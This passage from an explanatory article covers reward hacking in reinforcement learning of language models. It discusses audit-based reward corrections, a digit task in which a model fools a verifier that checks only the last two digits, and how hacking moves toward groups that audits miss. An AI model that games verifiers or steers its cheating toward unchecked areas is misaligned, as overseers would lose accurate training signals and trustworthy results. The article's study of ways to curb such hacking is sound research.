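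Moya and colleagues avoid this by removing the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. In the example, the correction becomes λ × (−0.6, 0.8). By itself, it lowers hacks and raises correct answers by the same amount, λ. It must still outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward, so hacks fall only if λ is above 15.

One test of the method used a very small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, much as an owner might check only the end of a transcript. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose earlier digits were wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when audits covered a quarter of them.

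Despite these results, partial audits may not always work. The hacks that auditors find must be similar enough to the ones they miss that the same correction reduces both. If auditors examine only test files, the correction may not reduce invented sources, and may even make them more common. The effect of a correction that works at the start of training can also weaken or reverse as the model's behaviour changes.

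### Would training teach the model the audit rule?

A fixed rule for choosing what to audit leaves some hacks unchecked, and training can shift hacking towards them even if the model has no information about the audits. For example, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes and gave caught hacks the ordinary failure reward. The share of hacks that were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 answers passed rose from about half to over 80%, and the audited groups then contained no more hacks than random groups did.

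Hacking also returned in a run with a heavier penalty but a budget to check only a tenth of the passing answers. Hacking fell to 2% about halfway through, rose to 10% by the end, and reached 45% within ten more steps. With the −1 style penalty and a budget to check a third, hacking collapsed within about ten steps, before it spread. Checking a fifth was enough in two runs, but in a third, which started later in training, 31% of answers late in the run were still hacks. A fixed rule may therefore be safe if it is applied early and strongly enough.

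Checks also have to start while the model still produces some answers that aren't hacks. If all 16 answers to a prompt are hacks and the audit catches every one, they all receive −1. Their average is also −1, so every advantage is zero and the audit gives GRPO no training signal.

Some rules for choosing what to audit are easier to exploit than others. Whether an answer belongs to a low-pass group depends on the other answers to the same prompt, so the model can't avoid an audit just by changing that answer's content. A rule that covers edits to test files but never search results is much easier to exploit, because faults in search results always escape the audit. Any blind spot in the strong check creates the same problem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If auditors never notice a certain kind of false claim, more audits by the same people won't discourage it.

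Random audits give every passing answer a chance of being checked, but they make training noisier. A larger penalty for caught hacks can keep the average reward accurate by making up for the hacks that nobody checks. If a quarter of passing answers are checked, a caught hack gets −7, so the average reward for a hack is 0.25 × (−7) + 0.75 × 1 = −1. In the number task, this approach also suppressed hacking, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the fixed rule. Checking every passing answer gave about the same accuracy as the fixed rule, so the noise, not the size of the average penalty, seems to have lowered accuracy.

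Li and colleagues also tried a compromise that favoured groups with few passes but gave every group with a passing answer at least a 10% chance of an audit. In a single run, its accuracy was within about a point of the fixed rule's. Training used 1,498 strong checks, but the researchers had already used another 5,250 to decide how to set the probabilities.
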